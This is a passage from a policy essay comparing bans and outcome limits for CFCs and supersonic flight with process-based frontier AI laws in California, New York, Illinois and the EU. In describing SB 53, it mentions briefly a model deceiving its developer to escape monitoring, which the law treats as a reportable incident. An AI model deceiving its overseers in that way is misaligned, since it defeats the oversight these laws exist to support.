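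The study estimates the combined effect of the treaty, its amendments and the national laws that followed, so it cannot isolate the effect of a ban. Patents had already risen significantly by 1989, when the treaty still required only a 50 percent cut. But DuPont had committed to a complete phase-out the year before, and an ICI manager said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would disappear. The prospect of a ban may therefore have influenced patenting before any government had agreed to one.

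Much of the new work was innovation in Schumpeter's sense, since the molecules were old. But bringing them into use also required inventions, such as new manufacturing processes. Patents on lubricants, previously rare in this field, became important after 1987.

Private firms filed more than 96 percent of the patents. Of the 566 firms that patented CFC substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, and these newcomers accounted for 43 percent of the patents. Dugoua knows of no subsidy programme for the research, although NIST, a federal laboratory, also studied alternative refrigerants. The chemical companies paid for most of their own work and expected to recover the cost through higher prices.

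### Why this ban made research worthwhile

The treaty restricted a group of chemicals but not refrigeration, foam-making or the cleaning of electronics. A refrigerator maker could use any other method that worked, much as it could under an outcome threshold. The US ban on supersonic flight over land, by contrast, forbids the activity, so flying a quieter supersonic aircraft there would still be illegal.

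Electronics firms took full advantage of this freedom. Chemical companies had warned that CFC-113, the solvent used to clean circuit boards, would be especially hard to replace, and the US military's purchasing rules required CFC solvents. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced that a naturally derived cleaner could replace it. Other companies changed their production so that the boards needed no cleaning. The chemical companies lost a profitable market as their customers switched to these alternatives, and world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

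The original Montreal schedule also gave firms more time than the aerosol rule did. It ran for eleven years, with intermediate cuts that began to constrain firms well before the end. Spray makers had nine months between the final aerosol rule and the date they had to stop using CFCs, which was long enough to switch to a known propellant but not to test a new chemical for toxicity.

The Montreal Protocol set the same limits for competitors in different countries. US producers had earlier lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. The Protocol also required its members to ban imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined, so a firm that invested in substitutes had less reason to fear that a rival would undercut it by selling CFCs.

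Exemptions made a complete ban easier to accept. UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, which the treaty's members adopted in 1992, counted a use as essential only if it was necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and had no feasible and acceptable alternative. An outsider who invented an alternative could therefore end the exemption and win the market, though the exempt firm itself had less reason to look for one. Medical inhalers had been exempt since 1978, yet the most cited patent in Dugoua's sample covers an asthma spray that uses HFC-134a.

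A last-minute exception can be worse, because it rewards firms that delayed. American carmakers were slow to redesign their air conditioners, and about 140 million cars on the road still needed CFCs for repairs, so the US government asked DuPont to keep producing CFCs for another year.

The largest chemical companies also stood to gain from the ban. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and their margins were below average, partly because the aerosol ban had left the industry with too many factories. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skills to make them. To take invented figures, if a company sells 100 tonnes of a CFC a year at a profit of $50 a tonne, it makes $5,000. If a ban lets it sell 40 tonnes of a substitute at a profit of $1,000 a tonne, it makes $40,000 a year towards the cost of its research. Without the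 ban, its customers keep buying the cheaper CFC and it earns nothing from the substitute.

Carmakers in the 1960s had no such prospect, and it took outside suppliers to break their resistance to the catalytic converter. In the CFC industry, the regulated companies often supplied the remedy themselves. Maxwell and Briscoe call such an alliance between environmentalists and profit-seeking firms a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

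There is only one such treaty, so nobody can measure how much each condition mattered. The aerosol ban is a partial comparison because it also restricted a substance, set dates and exempted essential uses. The clearest difference is that spray makers already had cheap alternatives, while makers of refrigerators and air conditioners did not.

### Substitutes that caused a different harm

The treaty restricted chemicals only for the damage they did to ozone. HFCs contain no chlorine, so it did not limit them, however much they warmed the climate. Carmakers around the world adopted one of them, HFC-134a, for air conditioning. Tonne for tonne, it warms the climate far more than carbon dioxide but less than the CFC-12 it replaced. The switch therefore still helped the climate, but growing use of HFCs threatened to undo part of the gain.

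This was not a complete surprise. DuPont's 1986 statement had already discussed CFCs' contribution to the greenhouse effect. Falkner writes that governments and industry were so keen to get substitutes onto the market that they largely ignored warnings about HCFCs and HFCs. HCFCs also did some damage to ozone, and in 1992 the treaty's members agreed to phase them out too.

DuPont had argued against early limits on HCFCs, saying that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in them. The argument served the company's interests, but the problem is real. A firm will spend more on a substitute if it expects to sell it for decades, and a government that promises not to restrict the substitute for that long may have to tolerate a harm it discovers later.

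In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt manufacturer in the former East Germany, to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, which do not deplete ozone and warm the climate very little. Established manufacturers had rejected hydrocarbons, partly because they are flammable. By 1996, 90 percent of new household refrigerators in Germany used them, but American safety rules effectively kept such refrigerators out of the United States. The ozone treaty gave manufacturers no extra credit for choosing hydrocarbons over HFCs.

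Under a 1990 law, the EPA began reviewing the overall health and environmental effects of substitutes. It could forbid one only if a less harmful alternative was available. The treaty did not cover HFCs until its members adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The amendment, which took effect in 2019, phases them down. Chemists are still looking for better refrigerants, now with the help of machine learning, as in *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models* (2025).

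## Supersonic flight and the move from a speed ban to a boom limit

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, no matter how quietly they did it. This was a stricter kind of ban than the CFC phase-out. At the end of June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing it with an outcome threshold, a limit on the sonic boom that reaches the ground, as Revell (2026) reported in *'Lightning speed'*. But researchers had already worked out how to fly with little or no boom while the ban was in force, and the FAA chose its limit to fit one of their techniques.

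### How a boom forms and how to weaken it

An aircraft disturbs the air around it, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound, known as Mach 1. When the aircraft flies faster than that, the disturbances pile up into shock waves, which are almost instant jumps in air pressure. A NASA engineer told FlightGlobal that shock waves come off all the major parts of the aircraft, from nose to tail. On the long way down, they usually merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail. People on the ground hear the boom as a loud crack or a sound like thunder. The boom sweeps along the ground for as long as the aircraft stays above Mach 1, rather than occurring only at the moment it passes that speed.

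Engineers measure a boom's strength as overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, made a boom of about 2 psf.

One way to weaken the boom is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves don't merge. NASA had Lockheed Martin build the X-59 to test this idea. The aircraft is slender, and its nose is so long that the pilot needs a camera and a screen to see ahead. Aerospace America magazine compares the "thump" it should make to a car door shutting about 20 feet away.

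The other way, called Mach cutoff, bends the shock waves away from the ground without weakening them. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground than at cruising height. The lower part of a descending shock wave reaches the warmer air first and speeds up, which gradually turns the wave back upward. If the aircraft flies slowly enough, the wave turns before it reaches the ground. Only a fading disturbance, called an evanescent wave, continues down, and NASA researchers described it as a low rumble no louder than background street noise.

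In still air, the highest Mach number at which this works is the speed of sound at the ground divided by the speed of sound at the aircraft's height. In standard conditions these are about 761 and 660 miles per hour:

761 ÷ 660 ≈ Mach 1.15

Wind changes the permitted Mach number but barely changes the speed over the ground. An aircraft could fly at 821 miles per hour through the air, or Mach 1.24, into a 60-mile-an-hour headwind, but only 701, or Mach 1.06, with a tailwind of the same strength. Its ground speed is 761 miles per hour in both cases. An ordinary airliner at Mach 0.85 does about 561 in still air, so Mach cutoff allows a gain of about 36 percent at most. The X-59's planned speed of Mach 1.4, or 924 miles per hour, is far too fast for Mach cutoff in still air, so it has to rely on its shape to quiet the boom.

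Mach cutoff also depends on the weather and the terrain. The crew needs to know the temperature and wind along the whole route, and the limit is lower over mountains, where the air at the surface is colder. The upper atmosphere can also bend the wave back down, causing a secondary boom a long way off. These are generally much quieter than ordinary booms, and people outdoors may not notice them, but they can cause vibrations indoors.

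### Why the FAA banned speed

In 1964, before it banned supersonic flight, the FAA had military jets make more than 1,200 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's new proposal, explains that the agency did not set a limit on the boom itself at the time because researchers could not identify an acceptable level, and nobody could monitor or control booms well enough to enforce one. The FAA instead prohibited any speed above Mach 1, though it said then that it had no objection to speed itself.

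Speed was a good proxy in one respect, because an aircraft that stays below Mach 1 makes no boom. But a quiet supersonic aircraft flies just as fast as a loud one, so making it quieter did nothing to help its maker comply. (A limit on the computing power used to train an AI model has the same drawback, since a safer training method need not use less of it.)

The FAA did leave a way to test new ideas. Under a special flight authorisation, a company can fly supersonic for research in a set area. One stated purpose was to let future aircraft show that they could fly without a boom reaching the ground. But the agency never said how quiet an aircraft would have to be for the ban to end, so a successful test earned a company no right to sell anything. The FAA has issued only four of these authorisations:

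- SpaceShipOne, a private rocket plane, in 2003;
- the Gulfstream 650, a business jet that normally cruises below Mach 1, in 2010;
- the XB-1, a test aircraft built by the company Boom Supersonic, in 2024;
- an uncrewed aircraft from the company Hermeus in 2026.

In 1978 the FAA extended the rule to aircraft still outside the country, after booms from offshore flights reached the coast. Supersonic flight over the open ocean remained legal.

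### Who paid for the research

Albert George and Richard Seebass of Cornell University worked out how an aircraft's shape could reduce its boom around 1970, at about the time of the ban. The first convincing flight test of their theory came about thirty years later. In 2003 Northrop Grumman flew an F-5 fighter with a reshaped nose, in a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with NASA's help. Instruments on the ground recorded a weaker boom from it than from an unmodified F-5 flying the same path.

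Companies contributed too. In 2006 Gulfstream built a telescoping spike to break up the shock wave from an aircraft's nose, and NASA flew it on an F-15. But the largest step was again a public one, a $247.5 million contract that NASA gave Lockheed Martin in 2018 to build the X-59. NASA plans to give the results to regulators and the design tools to American manufacturers.

Mach cutoff has a similar history. In 1975 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, published guidance on how to fly aircraft so as to keep booms away from land and people. NASA's Farfield Investigation of No-boom Thresholds (FaINT) later measured what reaches the ground, and NASA released software that predicts where a boom will go. Two private companies built business plans on the technique. Aerion designed a business jet around it and closed in 2021 when it could not raise enough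 money. Boom Supersonic built the XB-1, mostly with investors' money.

Invention continued under the ban, but much of it came from agencies that did not need to sell aircraft. Companies profit from research only if it leads to a product they are allowed to sell, whereas NASA could count a good measurement as a success. Public research on quiet supersonic flight led to test aircraft and software but no airliner. Similarly, early public research on sulphur scrubbers put almost no equipment into American power plants until a rule made utilities buy it.

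### What the XB-1 and the X-59 have shown

The FAA dates the XB-1's demonstration of Mach cutoff to 10 February 2025, the day Boom Supersonic announced it. The aircraft had first passed Mach 1 on 28 January. The company said that no audible boom had reached the ground. This agrees with NASA's earlier measurements of other aircraft, so there is little reason to doubt that the technique works. Using it every day is much harder. Boom could choose when to fly a small test aircraft over the Mojave Desert, but an airline has to keep to a timetable and cross the country in all kinds of weather. The FAA describes routine supersonic flight without a boom as new and novel.

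The X-59 has flown much more, but less has been reported about its sound. According to NASA (2026), it reached about Mach 1.1 on 5 June 2026 and, a week later, Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and altitude it needs for its later flights over towns. Neither flight showed how loud the aircraft is, because an older supersonic jet flew alongside to monitor it and that jet's booms obscured any noise the X-59 made (NASA, 2026).

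The sound tests had not begun by the autumn. AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026) reported more than 40 flights and described acoustic testing as the next phase. Ryan (2026), in *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*, reported much the same in late November, when the aircraft had reached Mach 1.53. After the sound tests, NASA intends to fly over several American communities and ask residents what they think of the noise. Low-boom shaping therefore has the better-funded aircraft, but the evidence to support it has not yet been collected.

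### The proposed limit

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban, replace it with an interim noise standard and adopt a final standard within two years. A bill called the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act would let aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if no boom reached the ground. The House had passed it by early June 2026, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026).

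The FAA's proposal would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom's overpressure at the surface does not exceed 0.11 psf, about an eighteenth of Concorde's. The operator would also have to show the FAA beforehand that it can meet the limit and has a way of staying within it, and obey any conditions the FAA attaches.

The FAA settled on 0.11 psf using two sets of measurements. In the FaINT project, NASA flew in normal weather at speeds and heights where Mach cutoff should work, and recorded the pressure that remained at the surface. In a 1980 study, the Transportation Department's research centre, now called Volpe, put microphones and vibration sensors in New England, logged small changes in pressure, and used airline schedules and radar tracks to match them with Concorde flights. These were secondary booms, which had travelled through the upper atmosphere. The FAA combined the two sets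 and looked for the level at which only evanescent waves and unheard secondary booms remained.

This procedure identifies where a boom has effectively disappeared. It does not establish how much boom people can tolerate, which the FAA says it lacks the data to determine. The agency had no acceptable level in 1973 either. But by 2026 someone could demonstrate a supersonic flight with effectively no boom, so the agency could set a limit without deciding how much boom was acceptable.

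The new permission would be far more useful to a company than the old authorisation:

| | Special flight authorisation | Proposed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed purpose | Research and testing | Any civil flight, including passenger service |
| Area | A set test area | The whole country |
| Duration | A year at most, by the FAA's assumption | As long as the operator still meets the criteria |
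| Boom at the surface | Allowed | No more than 0.11 psf |
| Operator's paperwork | About $111,000 per application | About $19,000, once per aircraft type |

The FAA estimates that the reduced paperwork would save industry and government a combined $2.4 million over five years. Developing an airliner costs billions of dollars, so if the proposal encourages research, it will be because companies could sell what they invent.

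### How an operator would comply

Operators could choose how to keep the boom below the limit and how to prove it. For example, an operator might use Mach cutoff with its own weather forecasts and an autopilot that holds the aircraft below the critical speed. To prove that this works, it could place microphones under the flight path or propose a computer model. The FAA would ask, among other things, whether real measurements supported the method and whether the operator had documented its assumptions. The agency expects the first operators to rely on flight tests and later ones to use models validated by those tests.

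This freedom creates a risk like the one in the diesel cases, where engines did well in a test but badly on the road. After the initial demonstration, the operator would need no approval for individual flights or routes. Mach cutoff depends on the weather, so a demonstration on a calm day is weak evidence of how a flight through shifting winds will go. The FAA is considering whether to make applicants name their weather source, their prediction model and their method of controlling speed. But it has also asked whether it should review only how an operator demonstrates compliance, and not how it operates the aircraft. That would make the demonstration a poorer guide to everyday flying. However, anyone with a suitable microphone under the flight path could check a boom limit, much as university researchers checked Volkswagen's cars.

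The FAA's proposal also leaves out the loudest booms, called "focus booms". These can form when an aircraft accelerates through Mach 1 or turns sharply, which concentrates its shock waves. The FAA excludes them because they are brief and affect a small area, and because pilots can manage them by accelerating gently and planning where to do so. That is reasonable for a handful of flights, but aircraft on regular services might accelerate over the same places every day, and the rule would give the people living there little protection.

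### Pressure and loudness

William Crossley of Purdue University objected to the choice of measurement. He told Aerospace America that a pressure level alone cannot show how annoying a flight will be, and that a standard based on human hearing might be more straightforward. Victor Sparrow, an acoustics researcher at Pennsylvania State University, thought the limit would probably protect the public until better data were available. He particularly liked that it covers secondary booms far from the aircraft as well as the sound directly below.

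A sonic boom is noisy because the pressure rises suddenly, which helps explain Crossley's objection. A change of 0.11 psf is roughly the difference in air pressure between two points 17 inches apart in height. People don't hear that change when they sit down, because it happens slowly, but in a sonic boom the pressure rises in 3 to 6 milliseconds. Shaping an aircraft can soften the rise as well as lower the peak, so two aircraft with the same overpressure could sound quite different. Under a limit on pressure, a designer gets no credit for softening the rise.

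Both men may be right, because they are answering slightly different questions. At a limit as low as 0.11 psf, most permitted booms should be hard to hear, so the limit probably does protect people. Crossley's point would matter much more if the FAA later allowed stronger booms, because the agency would then have to separate tolerable booms from intolerable ones.

In August 2025, before choosing a limit, the FAA met six manufacturers, including Boom, Gulfstream and Boeing, and two trade associations. The agency says they favoured a gradual move from the speed ban to a performance standard. Boom welcomed the published draft but said it would comment formally after a full assessment. The FAA allowed 45 days for comments and invited evidence for a different limit. It does not seem to have issued a final rule yet. In late November Ryan still described regulators as developing noise standards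 for overland supersonic flight.

### A limit that followed the technique

When Congress set the car exhaust limits in 1970, no carmaker could meet them. The FAA, by contrast, cites the demonstrations by Boom and NASA as its reason for thinking a complete ban is no longer appropriate. It derived its boom limit from flights in which Mach cutoff had already succeeded, so the limit cannot have forced the invention of that technique.

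The prospect of a limit might still have encouraged the work, as the prospect of CFC controls encouraged DuPont. There were some signs of change in 2008, when the FAA acknowledged continuing interest in supersonic aircraft, and in 2018, when Congress told it to take the lead in developing rules for them. But Boom planned its airliner mainly for ocean routes, where the ban did not apply, so it had a reason to build a supersonic aircraft whether or not the ban ended. NASA had been studying booms for decades before 2008.

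The 0.11 psf limit also favours Mach cutoff over low-boom design. The FAA says it will not permit low-boom flights above that level, because more research is needed on whether the design can work in commercial aircraft. If the X-59's thump exceeds the limit, an airliner based on it would remain barred from supersonic flight over land, even if people under the flight path hardly noticed the sound. The agency accepts that future designs might get below 0.11 psf through shape alone, but it expects the first operators to use Mach cutoff. In practice, the proposed limit is therefore close to an equipment rule, like the 1979 sulphur rule, at least for the next few years.

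Test pilots have already met the limit using Mach cutoff, but no airline has done so daily, and companies may need better weather data and flight controls to do it. The limit could plausibly lead to useful inventions there. For low-boom shaping, 0.11 psf may be very demanding, but it has no deadline and the FAA plans to replace it. A company designing a low-boom airliner has good reason to wait for the permanent standard rather than spend heavily on meeting a temporary one.

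### What the law lets the FAA demand

The FAA's caution comes partly from its governing statute, which requires it to protect public health and welfare from aircraft noise and sonic booms. The FAA must also consider whether a rule is economically reasonable, technologically practicable and appropriate for the type of aircraft. This is closer to American car regulation before 1970, when officials could require only what existing technology could deliver, than to the Clean Air Act that followed.

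The FAA's duty to consider practicability affected how it treated Concorde. In 1978 the agency wanted new supersonic aircraft to meet the same airport noise limits as other new aircraft, but it did not require this of the existing Concordes because it judged that they could not practicably comply at a reasonable cost. It even exempted those that had flown before 1980 from an older, looser limit. In 1990 it proposed holding future supersonic aircraft to the ordinary airport limits, but it withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. Such a duty does not strictly forbid a technology-forcing limit, but an agency that set one would risk a lawsuit.

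The 2026 proposal has less immediate effect because it does not set rules for take-off and landing noise, which the FAA must do before it can approve a new type of supersonic airliner. The agency therefore does not expect anyone to apply for approval based on the boom limit alone. If a company did apply, the FAA would have to write a rule for that particular aircraft. ICAO's environmental committee endorsed an international standard for take-off and landing noise in February 2025, and the FAA intends to consider it.

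The permanent American standard is due by 6 June 2027. It will cover take-off, landing and supersonic cruising, and the president's order requires the FAA to weigh community acceptability as well as cost and feasibility. NASA designed the X-59 programme to supply evidence on community acceptability. But as of late November 2026 the sound tests were still to come, with the community flights after them, so the main results may arrive too late. The FAA would then have to keep a limit close to the present one, guess at a looser one, or miss its deadline.

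The order also calls for regular reviews so that the standard can reflect later advances in noise reduction. These reviews could keep pressure on manufacturers, but could also give them the same incentive to hide what they can do that carmakers had.

ICAO does not expect to complete an international standard for low-boom flight until 2031. The FAA considered waiting for it but decided that the delay would hold the industry back. Moving first lets American companies start sooner but exposes them to commercial risk, because an airliner designed to the American limit might not meet the international one, and airlines usually want aircraft they can fly in many countries.

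### Did the ban hold back investment?

The president's order treats the ban as a barrier to supersonic technology, and the FAA calls it an unnecessary restraint on the growth of American aviation. There is a good argument for this view, since flights across the United States are an obvious market for faster aircraft, and until now even an inventor who completely solved the noise problem could not have served it. There were also only four special authorisations in more than fifty years, which suggests that little private testing took place, although that number excludes government aircraft and flights over the sea.

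The opposing argument is that supersonic airliners cost too much to build and run. Flying faster than sound creates much more drag, so the engines burn more fuel. The ICCT, the research group behind the American diesel tests, estimated in 2018 that new supersonic airliners could use five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary ones. Concorde was allowed to fly supersonic over the Atlantic, probably the best route in the world for it, yet only 14 entered airline service, and the British and French governments never recovered its development cost. In the 1990s NASA and Boeing worked on an airliner that would have flown supersonic only over water. NASA ended the programme in 1999, after Boeing cut back its share because it didn't expect a profitable aircraft in the near future.

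The order of events in the early 1970s does not settle the matter. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's first supersonic airliner in March 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973. Both decisions came before the final ban and before the oil crisis later in 1973. But the FAA had proposed the ban in April 1970, so Congress and the airlines already knew it was likely.

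In terms of the earlier calculation, the ban lowers q, the chance that a company will be allowed to use what it invents, and high fuel and development costs lower V, the value of the market. When V was 1,000, moving from a ban to a firmly enforced threshold was enough to make research costing 100 worthwhile. But if high running costs cut V to 400, the expected return under the threshold is only 72, which is less than the research costs. Private research would then require replacing the ban, but that alone would not be enough.

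The closest thing to a comparison is the ocean routes, which the ban never covered. No company brought a new supersonic airliner into service there after Concorde, which suggests that cost alone was enough to discourage the aircraft. The ban could still have done harm by discouraging research on the boom. An airliner that goes supersonic only over the sea has little need to be quiet, so even a thriving ocean market would have given companies almost no reason to pay for that research.

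## AI laws that prescribe a process

The FAA could propose a limit on sonic booms because researchers had measured them. Lawmakers have no comparable measurement of the danger from an AI model. The frontier AI laws enacted so far, in the European Union and three American states, mostly require developers to plan, test, report and publish. These are process rules, although parts of the European law come close to requiring a result.

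### The American state laws

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

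A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. They include how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model may be dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects an unreleased model from theft. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts as such an incident if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

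The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to report them.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition determines which risks a developer's safety framework has to address, but it doesn't set an outcome threshold that the model must meet. A developer that finds such a risk and describes it honestly can still release the model without breaking SB 53, unless its own framework forbids the release.

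New York's legislature originally went further. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as it passed in June 2025, banned developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. The bill also required appropriate safeguards against that risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that removed the ban by replacing the whole text with one modelled on California's law.

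The ban was the closest any of the three states came to a limit on risk. Courts have long applied words like "unreasonable" in negligence cases, but the ban had no number, so a developer could not have known in advance how much safety was enough. Lawmakers removed the ban rather than making it more specific with a test or a figure.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Developers will pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, but the law gives it no express power to cap risk.

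Illinois added a yearly independent audit in a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. California's legislators put mandatory outside evaluation into SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported.

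The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether it "has substantially complied" with the law. The audit covers whether the developer followed its framework but not whether the framework was any good, so a developer that promises little can pass easily.

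### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, though the EU can also designate smaller ones. *Article 55* of the Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers to evaluate these models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", "assess and mitigate" the systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

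A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and a developer may show compliance in another way. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists ten commitments on safety and security. A signatory adopts a framework, identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, applies safeguards, and reports to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, signatories must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

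Besides prescribing steps, the Code requires signatories to apply safeguards "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", and to decide on that basis whether to keep developing, selling or using the model. This is structured like an outcome threshold, except that each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The drafters had considered more measurable requirements, but Lexis+ reported that the third draft, in March 2025, removed key performance indicators and left developers to define the criteria themselves.

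The European Commission could still object to criteria that were too loose, because following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves.

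| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Main duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Depends on severity | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
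| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes, of compliance |
| Highest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Limit on risk | "Acceptable" by the developer's own criteria | None | None | None |

### One developer's year

In 2028, when all four sets of rules should apply, a hypothetical developer earns $5 billion a year and is about to release a model well above both computing thresholds. Its filter blocks 90 percent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and its engineers think an expensive research project might produce one that blocks 99 percent.

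At the yearly review of its framework in January, the company could promise the better filter. But if the research then failed, it would have to publish a weaker framework and explain why, or face a penalty for breaking the one it had. A cautious lawyer would advise it to promise "appropriate filtering", which the old filter already provides.

In April the company releases the model. It publishes summaries of its risk assessments for the three states and sends a longer report to the AI Office. The new filter would make the summaries look better, and a few business customers might notice. But the company complies with the state laws with either filter, as long as it describes the filter truthfully.

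In July someone gets past the filter and causes a disaster. The company has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois, and 15 days to tell California. It can be fined for reporting late, but not for the incident itself if it followed its framework. The better filter might have prevented the deaths and the lawsuits and bad publicity that followed, but the company already had that reason to do the research before the laws existed.

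The auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, so a filter that is 99 percent effective gets no better result than one that is 90 percent effective.

The state laws do not directly reward the better filter at any point in this year. The European rules could reward it at one point, in April, when the company decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. If the old filter leaves too much risk, the new one makes the release possible. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the release is worth 1,000 and the research costs 100 and succeeds one time in five. If b is the chance that the company would have to hold the model back without the new filter, the expected return on the research is 0.2 × b × 1,000, which exceeds the cost only if b is above one half. A company that writes its own criteria can keep b close to zero. If the Commission insisted on stricter criteria, b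 would rise and the Code would begin to work like an outcome threshold.

The penalties do little to change this. A $1 million penalty is 0.02 percent of this company's revenue, though several violations would add up. The European maximum would be $150 million. Violations may also be hard to detect. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits should make violations easier to detect, but they will only show whether a company broke its promises.

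### Does any law require adequate safeguards?

In July 2026, ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* made the broader criticism that no existing law or proposal required developers' safety practices to address the risks adequately.

The claim is right about the three states. Their laws all require a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards before release. But the developer judges whether they are adequate, and no official can penalise it for judging badly if it followed its framework and made no misleading statements.

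Europe is a partial exception. The AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, and the Code requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" as well as acceptable risk. A developer that did almost nothing would probably break the Act, even if it had written a framework that required almost nothing. ARI's claim was about American federal law, and it holds up better there than for laws in general.

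Its claim about proposals is more debatable. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, would have made large developers hire a licensed auditor every six months. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the auditor would check compliance and assess whether the developer's efforts were adequate to address catastrophic risks. That goes well beyond the Illinois audit. ARI could fairly reply that requiring developers to have their safeguards assessed is different from requiring those safeguards to be adequate. But a published finding that a company's safeguards were inadequate would be hard for its customers and insurers to ignore.

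In November 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a safety framework template for companies to fill in, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53 (METR, 2025). METR said it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. It also said the template might not fully comply with either set of rules, so the template does not prove that an inadequate framework would pass. But METR clearly thought a company could cover the required headings without making a model safe enough.

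ARI had its own plan to promote, a blueprint it published the following month. Under that plan, the government would examine developers for both compliance and adequacy, and would never delegate the judgement of adequacy to a private auditor. Each review could raise federal standards but never lower the margin of safety they require. ARI also says the standards should take account of what has been proven feasible without being limited to it. A regulator with that power could demand results no developer had yet achieved, as Congress did of carmakers in 1970.

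However, one part of the blueprint could discourage invention. If a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator may require the same from everyone at the next review. This gives developers the same reason to keep quiet about improvements that carmakers had in the 1960s.

### The case for process rules

These laws contain no limit, which is consistent with the view of Coglianese and Crum, who recommend process rules for AI because its uses are so varied. They compare fixed barriers to guardrails on a road and prefer something like a dog's leash, which leaves room to explore as long as a person keeps hold of it. Under a process rule, a developer that discovers a new danger can add it to its plan at once, while a legislature might need years to write a limit for it.

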